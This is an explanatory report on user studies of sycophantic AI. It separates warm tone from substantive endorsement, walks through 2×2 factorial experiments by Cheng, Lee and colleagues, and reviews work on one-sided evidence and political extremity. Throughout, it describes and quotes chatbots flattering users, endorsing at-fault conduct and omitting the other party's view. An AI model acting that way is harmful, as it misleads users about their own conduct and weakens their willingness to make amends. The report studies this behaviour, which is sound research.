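# Flattering tone or substantive endorsement: what user studies show about the harm from sycophantic AI

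## What does it mean to separate tone from endorsement?

In AI research, sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to agree with, validate or praise its users more than is warranted. Early tests looked for it mainly in matters of fact. For example, a user asserts that 18 − 12 is 5, and the researchers check whether a model that can do the sum repeats the error. But much of what people discuss with chatbots, such as a quarrel with a friend, has no answer key. For such conversations, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term social sycophancy, which covers affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image as well as of factual claims. A reply can be socially sycophantic even if it contradicts the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you",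 the reply rejects the literal claim but still approves of the person.

A sycophantic reply usually tells users that their action, opinion or account of events is right, which this report calls endorsement. Its tone is typically warm and often complimentary. If an experiment compares a warm, approving reply with a cool, critical one, both tone and endorsement change, so either could explain a difference in how people react.

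### The parts of a reply

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel in which the user was at fault. The user had promised to help a friend move house, cancelled an hour beforehand because an evening at home seemed nicer, and lost their temper when the friend complained. "Tone" and "endorsement" are too coarse to describe everything the chatbot's reply might do, so it helps to distinguish five parts.

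They correspond to five different cells in a scheme from *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). The review covers 70 papers and sorts the behaviours in them by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are explicit or implicit. The last column gives the number of papers in the matching cell, and a paper can be in more than one cell.

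| Part | What it is | In a reply about the quarrel | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth of style | Friendly, informal or personal wording | "Hey, I'm really glad you told me." | 5 |
| Flattery | Praise of the user or the user's message | "You're clearly a thoughtful friend." | 12 |
| Emotional validation | Acknowledgement that the user's feelings are understandable, with no judgment of the action | "It makes sense that the argument upset you." | 11 |
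| Endorsement | A verdict that the user's action, opinion or account is right | "Cancelling was reasonable." | 30 |
| Evidence selection | Mainly the facts and arguments that favour the user's view | "Moving is exhausting, and removal firms take late bookings." | 16 |

Emotional validation and endorsement are easy to confuse because both are comforting. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) scores them separately, classing emotional validation as linguistic expression and moral endorsement as substantive content. It found that across eight language models, 76% of replies to personal questions contained emotional validation, compared with 22% of replies written by people. An experiment that uses ordinary chatbot replies is therefore likely to include a good deal of emotional validation, even if it is designed to test something else.

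An AI can be sycophantic in the evidence it selects, without giving a verdict or saying anything kind. The sentence about the removal firm in the table may be true, but the reply leaves out the friend standing among boxes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of selection, in which 557 participants tried to discover a rule. Some received feedback that confirmed their current guess, and others received feedback that counted against it.

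Flattery is hard to classify because a compliment can accompany any advice, including advice to apologise, but is also an evaluation. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as positive evaluative statements about a user's attributes, performances or products, and codes praise of the person, the process and the outcome separately. In the quarrel, whether praise endorses what the user did depends largely on what is being praised. "Thank you for such a clear account" praises the message without evaluating the broken promise. "You're clearly a thoughtful friend" praises the user's character, and a reader could fairly infer that a thoughtful friend had not behaved so badly. "You handled that with real maturity" praises the conduct itself, so it is an endorsement. An experimenter who adds praise to a reply may therefore add endorsement unintentionally. *Be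 Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), for instance, separates an assistant's stance from its demeanor but counts explicit praise and validation as demeanor.

Vennemeyer and colleagues measure excess praise by subtracting the praise a contribution warrants, given its quality and the user's expected ability, from the praise in the reply. Congratulating someone on adding 5 and 5 is fine for a small child but excessive for a professor of mathematics. Similarly, stipulating that the user was at fault in the quarrel makes any endorsement unwarranted, but doesn't settle whether a friendly greeting is unwarranted too.

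Evidence from inside language models suggests that agreement and praise are separate behaviors. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) examined models' activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its next word. Agreement with a user's false claims and praise of the user lay along nearly perpendicular directions. When the researchers pushed the activations along either direction, that behavior increased and the other stayed nearly unchanged. A developer could therefore, in principle, reduce one and keep the other, though these results don't show whether users react to them differently.

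Readers can distinguish the parts of sycophancy too, though less clearly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate chatbots in written conversations. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Correlations between the groups ranged from .27 to .62, high enough that a reader's impression of one could affect their impression of another.

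It is doubtful that warmth alone counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues had 106 experts rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Openly siding with the user's position averaged about 1.1, and doing so through framing or omission averaged about 1.2. Explicit behaviour towards the person, such as unwarranted praise, averaged about the same, but implicit behaviour, such as deference or softened feedback, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. A warm tone might still do harm, but much of the field does not classify that harm as sycophancy.

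Social psychologists made a similar distinction decades before chatbots. In *Ingratiation* (1964), Edward E. Jones treated praising other people and conforming to their opinions as separate tactics for becoming more likeable. Gordon later pooled the research in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* and found a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a clearly stronger one on liking, with the size depending on the tactic and how transparent it was. These findings apply only partly to AI. A human flatterer wants something, whereas AI sycophancy emerges from training data and design choices, as Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding*. Gordon's outcomes also concern what people think of the flatterer, so they give little guidance on what people come to think of their own conduct, which is much of the worry about chatbots.

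### Four replies to one quarrel

To find out which part of a reply produces an effect, researchers have to vary the parts independently. Testing tone and endorsement in the quarrel takes four replies, one for each combination.

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| No endorsement | "Cancelling an hour beforehand was unfair to your friend. You should apologise." | "Hey, I'm really glad you told me. Cancelling an hour beforehand was unfair to your friend. You should say sorry." |
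| Endorsement | "Cancelling an hour beforehand was reasonable. You do not need to apologise." | "Hey, I'm really glad you told me. Cancelling an hour beforehand was reasonable. You don't need to say sorry." |

The warm wording is the same in both rows and contains no compliment or remark about the user's feelings. If only the warm endorsing reply had included "you're such a caring person", any difference in effect between the two warm replies could have come from the compliment rather than the endorsement.

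Researchers who randomly assign each participant to one of these replies are using a 2×2 factorial design, which includes every combination of two features with two levels each. In a hypothetical study of this kind, participants imagine themselves as the user, read their assigned reply and rate how far they were in the right, from 1 (entirely wrong) to 7 (entirely right). The averages below are invented.

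| | Neutral tone | Warm tone | Effect of warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No endorsement | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Endorsement | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Effect of endorsement | 2.0 | 2.6 | |

A feature's main effect is its effect averaged over the levels of the other feature. The main effect of endorsement is the average of 2.0 and 2.6, or 2.3 points, and the main effect of tone is the average of 0.2 and 0.8, or 0.5 points. The interaction is how much one feature's effect changes when the other is present, which here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. In these made-up data, a warm tone has little effect on people who read criticism and a larger effect on people who read approval.

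The same information fits in one equation:

Y = a + b1·endorsement + b2·tone + b3·endorsement·tone

Y is the predicted rating. Endorsement equals 1 if the reply endorses the action and 0 otherwise, and tone equals 1 if the reply is warm and 0 if it is neutral. The rating after the neutral critical reply is a = 3.0, and the other coefficients are b1 = 2.0, b2 = 0.2 and b3 = 0.6. The predicted rating after the warm endorsing reply is the sum of all four terms, 3.0 + 2.0 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 5.8. With this coding, b2 is the effect of tone among people who received no endorsement, while the main effect of tone is 0.5. Coding the levels as −½ and +½ instead makes b1 and b2 the main effects and leaves b3 unchanged. Published tables use both conventions, so a "tone coefficient" can mean either effect.

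Now suppose the researchers had written only the warm endorsing reply and the neutral critical one. They would have found a difference of 2.8 points, which is b1 + b2 + b3, but could not have separated the three terms. The difference might be due entirely to endorsement or entirely to tone. A condition that changes several features together is called a bundled treatment. Researchers can use one to show that the features have an effect in combination, which is worth knowing if chatbots really combine them, but they cannot tell which feature caused it.

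An interaction between tone and endorsement can mask the effect of tone. If warmth raised trust by 0.6 points in a critical reply and lowered it by 0.6 in an approving one, the main effect of tone would be zero even though tone affected trust in both cases. Interactions are also harder to measure precisely than main effects. With equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect. Given 200 people per reply and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.2 points either side of a main effect and about 0.4 either side of the interaction. A finding of "no significant interaction" in a study of that size therefore does not rule out a modest one.

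The 0 in the coding also involves a choice, since "no endorsement" could mean disapproval, as in the example, or taking no side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, partly because readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared an affirming assistant with an impartial one and gave both identical instructions on tone. When the comparison is with disapproval, b1 includes the effect of criticism as well as the effect of approval, so the two kinds of study do not estimate quite the same quantity. Approval also varies in degree, and *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) grades replies on five levels of validation.

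### What the studies measure

Y can stand for different outcomes, and the coefficients need not be the same for each. Perceived rightness, the rating used above, is how far participants see themselves as in the right in a conflict. Repair intention is their stated willingness to make amends, which doesn't show whether they later do so. The 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gives the three statements used to measure it: that the participant should apologise, should do something to make things better, and should change certain aspects of themselves so that it would not happen again.

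In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measure how extreme people's political views become and whether people grow overconfident. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measures whether advice moves participants' choices further towards their initial leanings or away from them and, on tasks with a correct answer, whether it improves accuracy. Evidence selection seems more likely to matter for these outcomes than for the quarrel, since a person deciding how to vote or invest has more use for facts.

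Other outcomes measure trust in the assistant, either in its capability (performance trust) or in its integrity (moral trust). In the questionnaire that Cheng, Lee and colleagues use, performance trust combines ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the assistant is. Moral trust combines six ratings, including how truthful, considerate and genuine the assistant is and whether it "has goodwill". Considerateness and goodwill are close to warmth, so an effect of tone on moral trust might partly reflect participants noticing the tone.

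Participants also rate the quality of the reply and how likely they are to use the assistant again for similar questions. Reliance goes beyond these ratings, because it means acting on an assistant's advice or actually returning to it. Someone might rate the warm, endorsing reply highly and still phone the friend to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues add outcomes that a single reading can hardly capture, including how understood people feel by an assistant over three weeks and how satisfied they are with their dealings with other people.

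### Why the answer matters

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, whose output it described as "overly flattering or agreeable". The phrase covers two problems with different remedies. If flattery or warmth causes the harm, a developer can instruct the model to write more plainly without changing its advice. But plainer prose will not help much if the harm comes from endorsement, because a user who broke a promise will still read that no apology is necessary.

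In the invented averages, changing the warm, endorsing reply to a neutral tone lowers perceived rightness from 5.8 to 5.0, while keeping the warmth and withdrawing the endorsement lowers it to 3.2. Other numbers could reverse that ranking, so the real coefficients are worth estimating. Withholding unwarranted endorsement is also harder than changing the tone. A chatbot can drop a friendly greeting without taking a view on the quarrel, but to withhold unwarranted endorsement it has to make some judgment about who was at fault, and it has only the user's side of the story.

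## Does a warm tone add to the effect of being told you were right?

Probably not, as far as people's view of their own conduct goes. The best evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues report three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. Study 2a has the same 2×2 design as the replies about the cancelled house move. In study 2b every reply has a neutral tone, and participants believe that it comes either from an AI or from another person. Study 3 moves to live conversations about participants' own conflicts. (Study 1 counted how often AI models endorse users and had no participants.)

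In all three experiments, endorsement made people more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. Only study 2a varied tone, which had no detectable effect on either outcome. A warm tone may, however, have increased trust in the AI when its replies were critical, but not when they were endorsing.

### Four conflicts, sixteen replies

For study 2a, Cheng, Lee and colleagues chose four posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. In all four, the forum blamed the poster but OpenAI's model GPT-4o did not. One poster shared the news of his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law had a miscarriage. Another called her sister delusional for expecting the poster's 16-year-old daughter to cook dinner. A 15-year-old told her mother at a birthday dinner that her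 aunt was the one who had really raised her. The last poster gave a cousin's teenage daughter designer presents, which upset the girl's mother. Each of the 804 participants read one post, imagined being the poster, and then read one reply.

The neutral-style endorsing replies were GPT-4o's own answers to the posts. For the critical replies in that style, the researchers had GPT-4o argue the other side, using the points made in the Reddit comment that blamed the poster. They then had it rewrite every reply in the more intimate, personal and casual tone of a close friend while keeping the content, which made four replies for each post. The excerpts below come from the replies about the pregnancy, which appear in full in the 2025 preprint.

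| | Neutral style | Warm style |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "You are in the wrong." Later: "This demonstrates a lack of consideration." | "Honestly, I do think you were in the wrong this time around." Later: "I'm here for you" |
| Endorsing | "You're not in the wrong." Later: "You handled the situation as cautiously as possible" | "Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong." Later: "you shouldn't beat yourself up" |

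The "neutral" style is therefore GPT-4o's ordinary manner in late 2024, at least when it agrees with the user. *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, telling reporters that the team kept the content the same and made the delivery "more neutral", but the rewriting went from neutral to warm. The direction doesn't affect the comparison between the two styles, but it means that nobody read an endorsing reply with GPT-4o's usual courtesies removed.

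The rewriting also changed the verdicts slightly in the user's favour. "Not in the wrong" became "definitely not in the wrong", and a "lack of consideration" became "a bit insensitive". The warm critical reply also left out a remark that such insensitivity might explain why the sister-in-law isn't close to the family. If these changes had any effect, they should have made people who read the warm replies feel more in the right, which would have made the experiment more likely to find an effect of tone.

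Praise is a bigger problem, because the style condition varied warmth and informality but did not vary praise independently. In the pregnancy example, the neutral endorsing reply already calls the user "thoughtful", and the warm one credits him with "a lot of empathy". Neither critical reply contains a comparable compliment. Since praise mostly accompanied endorsement, study 2a does not test the effect of flattery separately, and a null result for style leaves open whether flattery does harm.

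Emotional validation is also hard to separate from endorsement. The neutral endorsing reply tells the user that it is "understandable" to want to share such news, which is somewhere between validating a feeling and approving of an action. In a July 2026 exchange of letters in *Science*, quoted by Simanaitis in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Cheng and colleagues maintained that study 2a had isolated sycophancy from a warm, friendly style, but agreed that separating out the role of emotional validation was critical for designing interventions. In what follows, "effect of endorsement" therefore means the effect of a favourable verdict together with whatever praise and validation GPT-4o supplied with it.

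### Perceived rightness and repair

After reading the reply, participants wrote a few sentences about it and a message to the other person in the conflict. They then rated how right they had been, how willing they were to make amends, and what they thought of the AI. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. The table gives the regression coefficients from the preprint, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The last column is the sum of the first and third columns of figures.

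| Outcome | Endorsement, in neutral style | Warm tone, in critical replies | Interaction | Endorsement, in warm style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived rightness | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | 0.15 (−0.16 to 0.47) | −0.07 (−0.51 to 0.38) | 2.00 |
| Repair intention | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | 0.12 (−0.18 to 0.43) | −0.21 (−0.65 to 0.22) | −1.55 |
| Moral trust | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | 0.41 (0.04 to 0.78) | −0.63 (−1.16 to −0.10) | −0.02 |
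| Performance trust | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.16 (−0.16 to 0.48) | −0.38 (−0.84 to 0.07) | 0.09 |
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.26 (−0.07 to 0.59) | −0.42 (−0.90 to 0.05) | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of returning | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | 0.23 (−0.17 to 0.63) | −0.57 (−1.14 to 0.00) | 0.26 |

These column headings are correct only if the researchers coded each feature as 0 or 1, with the neutral critical reply as the baseline. The published averages fit 0/1 coding. Under that coding, the gap in moral trust between all endorsing and all critical replies should be the endorsement coefficient plus half the interaction, or 0.61 − 0.315 ≈ 0.30, and the preprint reports 0.29. If the researchers had used −½ and +½ instead, the gap would have been 0.61. We can't tell from this which style was coded as 0, but the variable is called anthropomorphism, so the human-like style was presumably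 coded as 1.

Endorsement raised people's ratings of how right they were by about two points, whether or not the reply was warm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues put the increase at roughly 62%, which implies averages of about 3.3 (somewhat in the wrong) after a critical reply and 5.3 (somewhat in the right) after an endorsing one.

Tone had little effect compared with endorsement. Warmth raised participants' ratings of how right they were by 0.15 points among those who read criticism and by 0.08 among those who read approval, and neither its main effect nor its interaction with endorsement was significant. The interval for the interaction is consistent with warmth adding up to 0.38 points to the effect of endorsement, which would be less than a fifth of that effect. The choice of conflict mattered more than tone. Participants who read about the aunt or the designer presents rated themselves about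 half a point less in the right than those who read about the pregnancy.

Repair intention followed the same pattern. Endorsement lowered it by 1.34 points in the neutral style and 1.55 in the warm style, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In ratings like these, participants could partly be repeating a verdict they had read a few minutes earlier. Their messages to the other person are a less direct measure, which the researchers analysed as an exploratory test of behaviour. Among participants who read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, while 50% of those who read an endorsing reply still did so. The difference is large, but the instructions asked participants to explain "why you are in the right or in the wrong", so the messages partly answer the same question as the rightness ratings. Participants also had nothing to lose by apologising to a fictional sister-in-law.

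The estimated effects of endorsement barely changed when the researchers controlled for the conflict, demographics, personality and experience with AI. The effect on perceived rightness was stronger among people with more favourable attitudes to AI, but this difference was not clearly replicated in study 3.

### Trust in a friendly critic

When the AI endorsed them, participants generally rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues had expected this, partly because earlier research found that people judge an algorithm to be fairer and more trustworthy when the outcome favours them.

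Moral trust is the exception to the finding that tone made no difference. Endorsement raised it by 0.61 points in the neutral style but had essentially no effect in the warm style (0.61 − 0.63 = −0.02). That calculation uses the preprint's interaction of −0.63. The *Science* article gives −0.57, which would make the warm-style effect 0.04, but this looks like a slip. In the preprint, −0.57 and the same confidence interval belong to the likelihood of returning, and an interaction of −0.57 would imply an average gap in moral trust of about 0.33 instead of the preprint's 0.29. The warm-style effect is close to zero with either figure.

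Moral trust was 0.41 points higher for the warm critical reply than for the neutral critical reply, 0.61 higher for the neutral endorsing reply and 0.39 higher for the warm endorsing reply. Warmth seems to have raised moral trust when the reply was critical, but it did not raise trust when the reply endorsed the user, and may have lowered it by about 0.2 points.

One possible reason is that considerateness and goodwill count towards moral trust, and a critic who adds "I'm here for you" gives some evidence of both. An AI that takes the user's side may already seem considerate. Another possibility is that friendliness on top of agreement looks insincere. Study 2a wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

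The moral-trust interaction may also be due to chance. The researchers tested six outcomes for both a main effect of style and an interaction, twelve tests in all, and this was the only result they reported as significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The interactions for performance trust, quality and returning point the same way, which mildly supports a real effect. But the same people gave all four ratings, and someone who trusts an AI will tend to rate its reply highly too, so this is much weaker support than four separate experiments would be.

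If the pattern is real, people gave the warm endorsing reply no more moral trust than the warm critical one, and hardly any more performance trust, yet it still raised perceived rightness by two points. That would mean people did not need to trust the endorsing AI more than the critical one to accept its more flattering account of their actions.

### The same reply from a person

Study 2b also suggests that trust and influence are separate. Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 801 new participants the neutral, AI-written replies from study 2a. They told some participants that the reply came from another person and the others that it came from an AI.

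Labelling the reply as coming from a human rather than an AI raised moral trust by 1.09 points (0.71 to 1.47), performance trust by 0.56 (0.22 to 0.90), the rated quality of the reply by 0.64 (0.30 to 0.99) and the likelihood of returning by 0.67 (0.26 to 1.08). The effect on moral trust was larger than that of endorsement (0.68). But the label had no significant effect on perceived rightness or repair intention, and it did not significantly change the effect of endorsement on either.

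A warm, informal style is one way to make an AI seem more like a person. If telling people outright that the adviser is human does not increase the effect of endorsement, it is less surprising that a warm tone doesn't either.

Endorsement raised perceived rightness by 1.55 points in study 2b, about half a point less than in study 2a, which used the same replies. The studies had different participants and slightly different procedures. Still, the half-point gap is a reason to give little weight to differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points between warm and neutral replies.

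Perceived objectivity, however, was associated with a larger effect. Among participants who saw the adviser as more objective, endorsement raised perceived rightness more (an interaction of 0.72) and lowered repair intention more (−0.52). The researchers conclude that sycophancy is more harmful when it appears objective. That is plausible, but they measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it at random, and participants who already felt in the right might well have called an adviser objective for agreeing with them.

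In their written reflections, 7% of participants who received endorsement described the AI as objective or unbiased without being prompted, compared with 8% of those who received criticism, according to an analysis in the preprint. One participant wrote that the AI had provided "helpful guidance free from bias".

### Eight turns about a real conflict

Imagining oneself as a stranger on Reddit is very different from asking for advice about one's own life, so participants in study 3 discussed a conflict they had actually had. The researchers recruited 1,713 people, screened out 881, mostly because they couldn't recall a conflict that closely matched one of four examples, and kept 800 after an attention check. In one example, someone goes to an ex's art show without telling their partner. In another, someone leaves a sibling off the guest list for a small party. The researchers chose fairly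 minor disputes in which either side might reasonably have a point.

Each participant then had an eight-turn conversation with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was instructed to view the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to view them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both were instructed to keep a "polite, respectful, and empathic tone" and to acknowledge the user's feelings where appropriate. Study 3 thus tried to hold tone and emotional validation constant while changing the verdict. The instructions cannot guarantee that it succeeded, since empathy probably comes across differently from an AI that calls the user's behavior unacceptable.

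Neither version was allowed to suggest an apology, or any other action, unless the user asked about one. If the critical AI had told people to apologize, a difference in repair intention might have shown only that people follow instructions.

The next table compares the effects of endorsement across the three experiments. For study 2a they are the effects in the neutral style.

| Outcome | Study 2a | Study 2b | Study 3 |
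|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived rightness | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Repair intention | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Moral trust | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | 0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Performance trust | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
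| Likelihood of returning | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | 0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The effects on perceived rightness and repair intention were at most half as large for real conflicts as in study 2a. Most of the drop in the effect on perceived rightness seems to come from participants who received criticism. Calculated from the published percentages, self-ratings in the three experiments were about 5.3, 5.1 and 5.2 for participants who received endorsement, and about 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2 for those who received criticism. Endorsement led to similar ratings whether the conflict was imaginary or real, but criticism was less effective at persuading people that they had been wrong in a real conflict.

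The Reddit forum had found the posters in studies 2a and 2b at fault, but the conflicts in study 3 were ambiguous by design. Some participants had presumably done nothing that called for an apology, so the AI was right to endorse them. The drop of 0.49 in repair intention therefore doesn't measure only apologies that people owed, and part of it may be the effect of criticism.

The type of conflict made a somewhat larger difference than endorsement did. People who had excluded someone were 0.67 points more willing to make amends than people who had got involved in someone else's business.

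Study 3 also complicates the result for moral trust. Both versions of the AI were instructed to be empathic, so if a kind manner removed the endorser's advantage in trust, the advantage should have been small here. It was 0.45 points, with an interval well above zero. Perhaps warmth removes the advantage only when the AI sounds like a close friend, which it did not in study 3, or perhaps people find it harder to trust even a polite critic when the criticism is about their own life. The interaction in study 2a could also have been due to chance. Warmth may well help a critic keep people's trust, but these experiments are weak evidence that it makes the critic as trusted as the endorser.

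The endorsing AI was realistically agreeable for its time. When the researchers gave the same conversations to the standard GPT-4o and to GPT-5, both endorsed users about as often as it did. But the conversations lasted only eight turns. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University and took no part in the research, says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model.

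### The missing other person

If friendliness does not explain these effects, something in the content of the replies presumably does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explored one possible explanation by measuring how often the two AIs in study 3 brought up the other person in the conflict. They used GPT-4o to label whether each reply mentioned that person and whether it considered why that person might see the situation differently. To check the labels, two experts labelled 100 replies for each question, and agreed with GPT-4o on 85% to 94% of them.

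The endorsing AI mentioned the other person less often than the critical AI did, and it considered their point of view much less often, in fewer than 10% of its replies. Someone worried about having hurt a sibling could discuss the incident for eight turns and hear almost nothing about how the sibling might have felt. The researchers suggest that this narrows people's attention to themselves, and they cite earlier experiments in which focusing on themselves made people less inclined to make amends.

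This supports an explanation based on content, because whether a reply considers the sibling's feelings depends on what it says, and both AIs had the same instructions about tone. More specifically, it suggests that the selection of evidence might explain part of the effect.

But the analysis is exploratory, and it describes what the AIs wrote without testing how the omission affected participants. The instruction to treat the user's actions as justified led the AIs both to endorse those actions and to not mention the other person, so participants who received one generally received the other. Either could have made them less willing to apologise.

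The replies in study 2a give some reason to doubt that silence about the other person's point of view is essential to the effect. The neutral endorsing reply about the pregnancy says "it's normal" for the sister-in-law to feel upset given her circumstances, and the warm version calls her reaction "understandable". Both then tell the user that he did nothing wrong. This is only one of the four conflicts, but the effect of endorsement on perceived rightness was almost unchanged, at 2.08 points, after controlling for which conflict people had read. A clearer test would add or remove the other person's point of view in an endorsing reply while keeping the verdict the same.

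## Do selected facts or validation make opinions more extreme?

For political opinions, selected facts seem to matter more than validation. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 participants. The last compared chatbots that offered facts with chatbots that only validated or challenged the user. People who talked to a chatbot that took their side had more extreme opinions afterward than people whose chatbot challenged them, but only if the chatbots supplied facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

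In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths offer an explanation for how facts can make opinions more extreme. They prove that if a chatbot chooses its evidence to fit what a person already thinks, even a perfectly rational person will grow more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

### Conversations about gun control

Attitude extremity is how far an opinion lies from the neutral middle of the scale. If one person's support for gun control rises from 70 to 73 out of 100 and another's falls from 30 to 27, both opinions have become more extreme, although their average is still 50. Certainty is a separate rating of how sure people are of their opinion.

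In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 people in the United States rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to validate and affirm the participant's perspective, and another to question the participant's beliefs and open them up to alternatives. A third version had no special instructions, and a control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 participants, GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

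Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic chatbot increased extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control group. Iyer does not say which experiment produced these figures, but gives them next to a result for an unprompted GPT-4 model, which suggests they come from the first experiment.

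If the 2.68 points are also relative to the control group, the two chatbots left people about 5 points apart. That is small compared with the gap in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, where approval and criticism left people's judgments of imagined conflicts about a third of the scale apart. But those participants had first read about the conflict a few minutes earlier, whereas many people have held their views on gun control for years. It would be alarming if one short chat moved those views by a third of the scale.

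Unprompted GPT-4o did not significantly increase the extremity of opinions, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to. The effects therefore apply to chatbots instructed to be sycophantic, and GPT-4o without those instructions may have been more balanced on this topic.

Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Someone who thinks a chatbot is unbiased has little reason to wonder which facts it left out. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This looks like an effect of the validation, because facts about immigration have no bearing on the user's intelligence, but Rathje and colleagues do not attribute it to either the selected facts or the validation in their abstract.

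A smaller experiment found less evidence that sycophancy makes opinions more extreme. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: objective, unprompted, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Opinions changed in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. Opinions moved away from neutral in 19% of discussions with the objective version, 28% with the unprompted and mildly sycophantic versions, and 26% with the strongly sycophantic version.

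The direction of change did differ significantly, with the objective version shifting people towards opposing these policies compared with the unprompted one. This is little evidence about extremity, because such a shift makes an opponent's view more extreme and a supporter's less so. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the unprompted one, but the test across all four versions was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.056). With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed effects as small as those in the gun control study. Even if it had detected them, it could not have shown whether agreement or tone was the cause, because, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge, their prompts did not control the two independently.

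### Facts without validation, validation without facts

Rathje and colleagues designed their third experiment to find the cause. It had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. They dropped the unprompted chatbot and split each of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots into one version that supplied facts and one that did not. The table shows the four combinations, with invented replies to someone who supports universal healthcare.

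| | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Uses facts to support the user's view: "You're right. The United States spends more per person on health than any country that covers everyone." | Only validates: "You're right, and you've clearly thought hard about this." |
| Disagreeable | Uses facts to challenge the user's view: "I'm not so sure. Patients in Canada often wait months for a hip replacement." | Only disagrees: "I'm not so sure. Plenty of people see this very differently." |

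When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the sycophantic version held more extreme views than people who talked to the disagreeable version. Iyer reports no difference between the two groups when the chatbots supplied no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove the effect on enjoyment.

This experiment is the most direct evidence so far on which part of a sycophantic reply changes opinions, but it does not rule out an effect of validation. Neither Iyer nor Hedrih gives the size of the differences. If the researchers kept the control group and divided participants equally, each of the five groups had about 237 people, and the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two groups would extend about 0.18 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Comparing people's ratings before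 and after the conversation should narrow the interval somewhat, but a small effect of validation could still have gone undetected. Finding a significant gap with facts and a non-significant gap without them also does not show that the gaps differ. That requires a test of the interaction, which Iyer does not mention.

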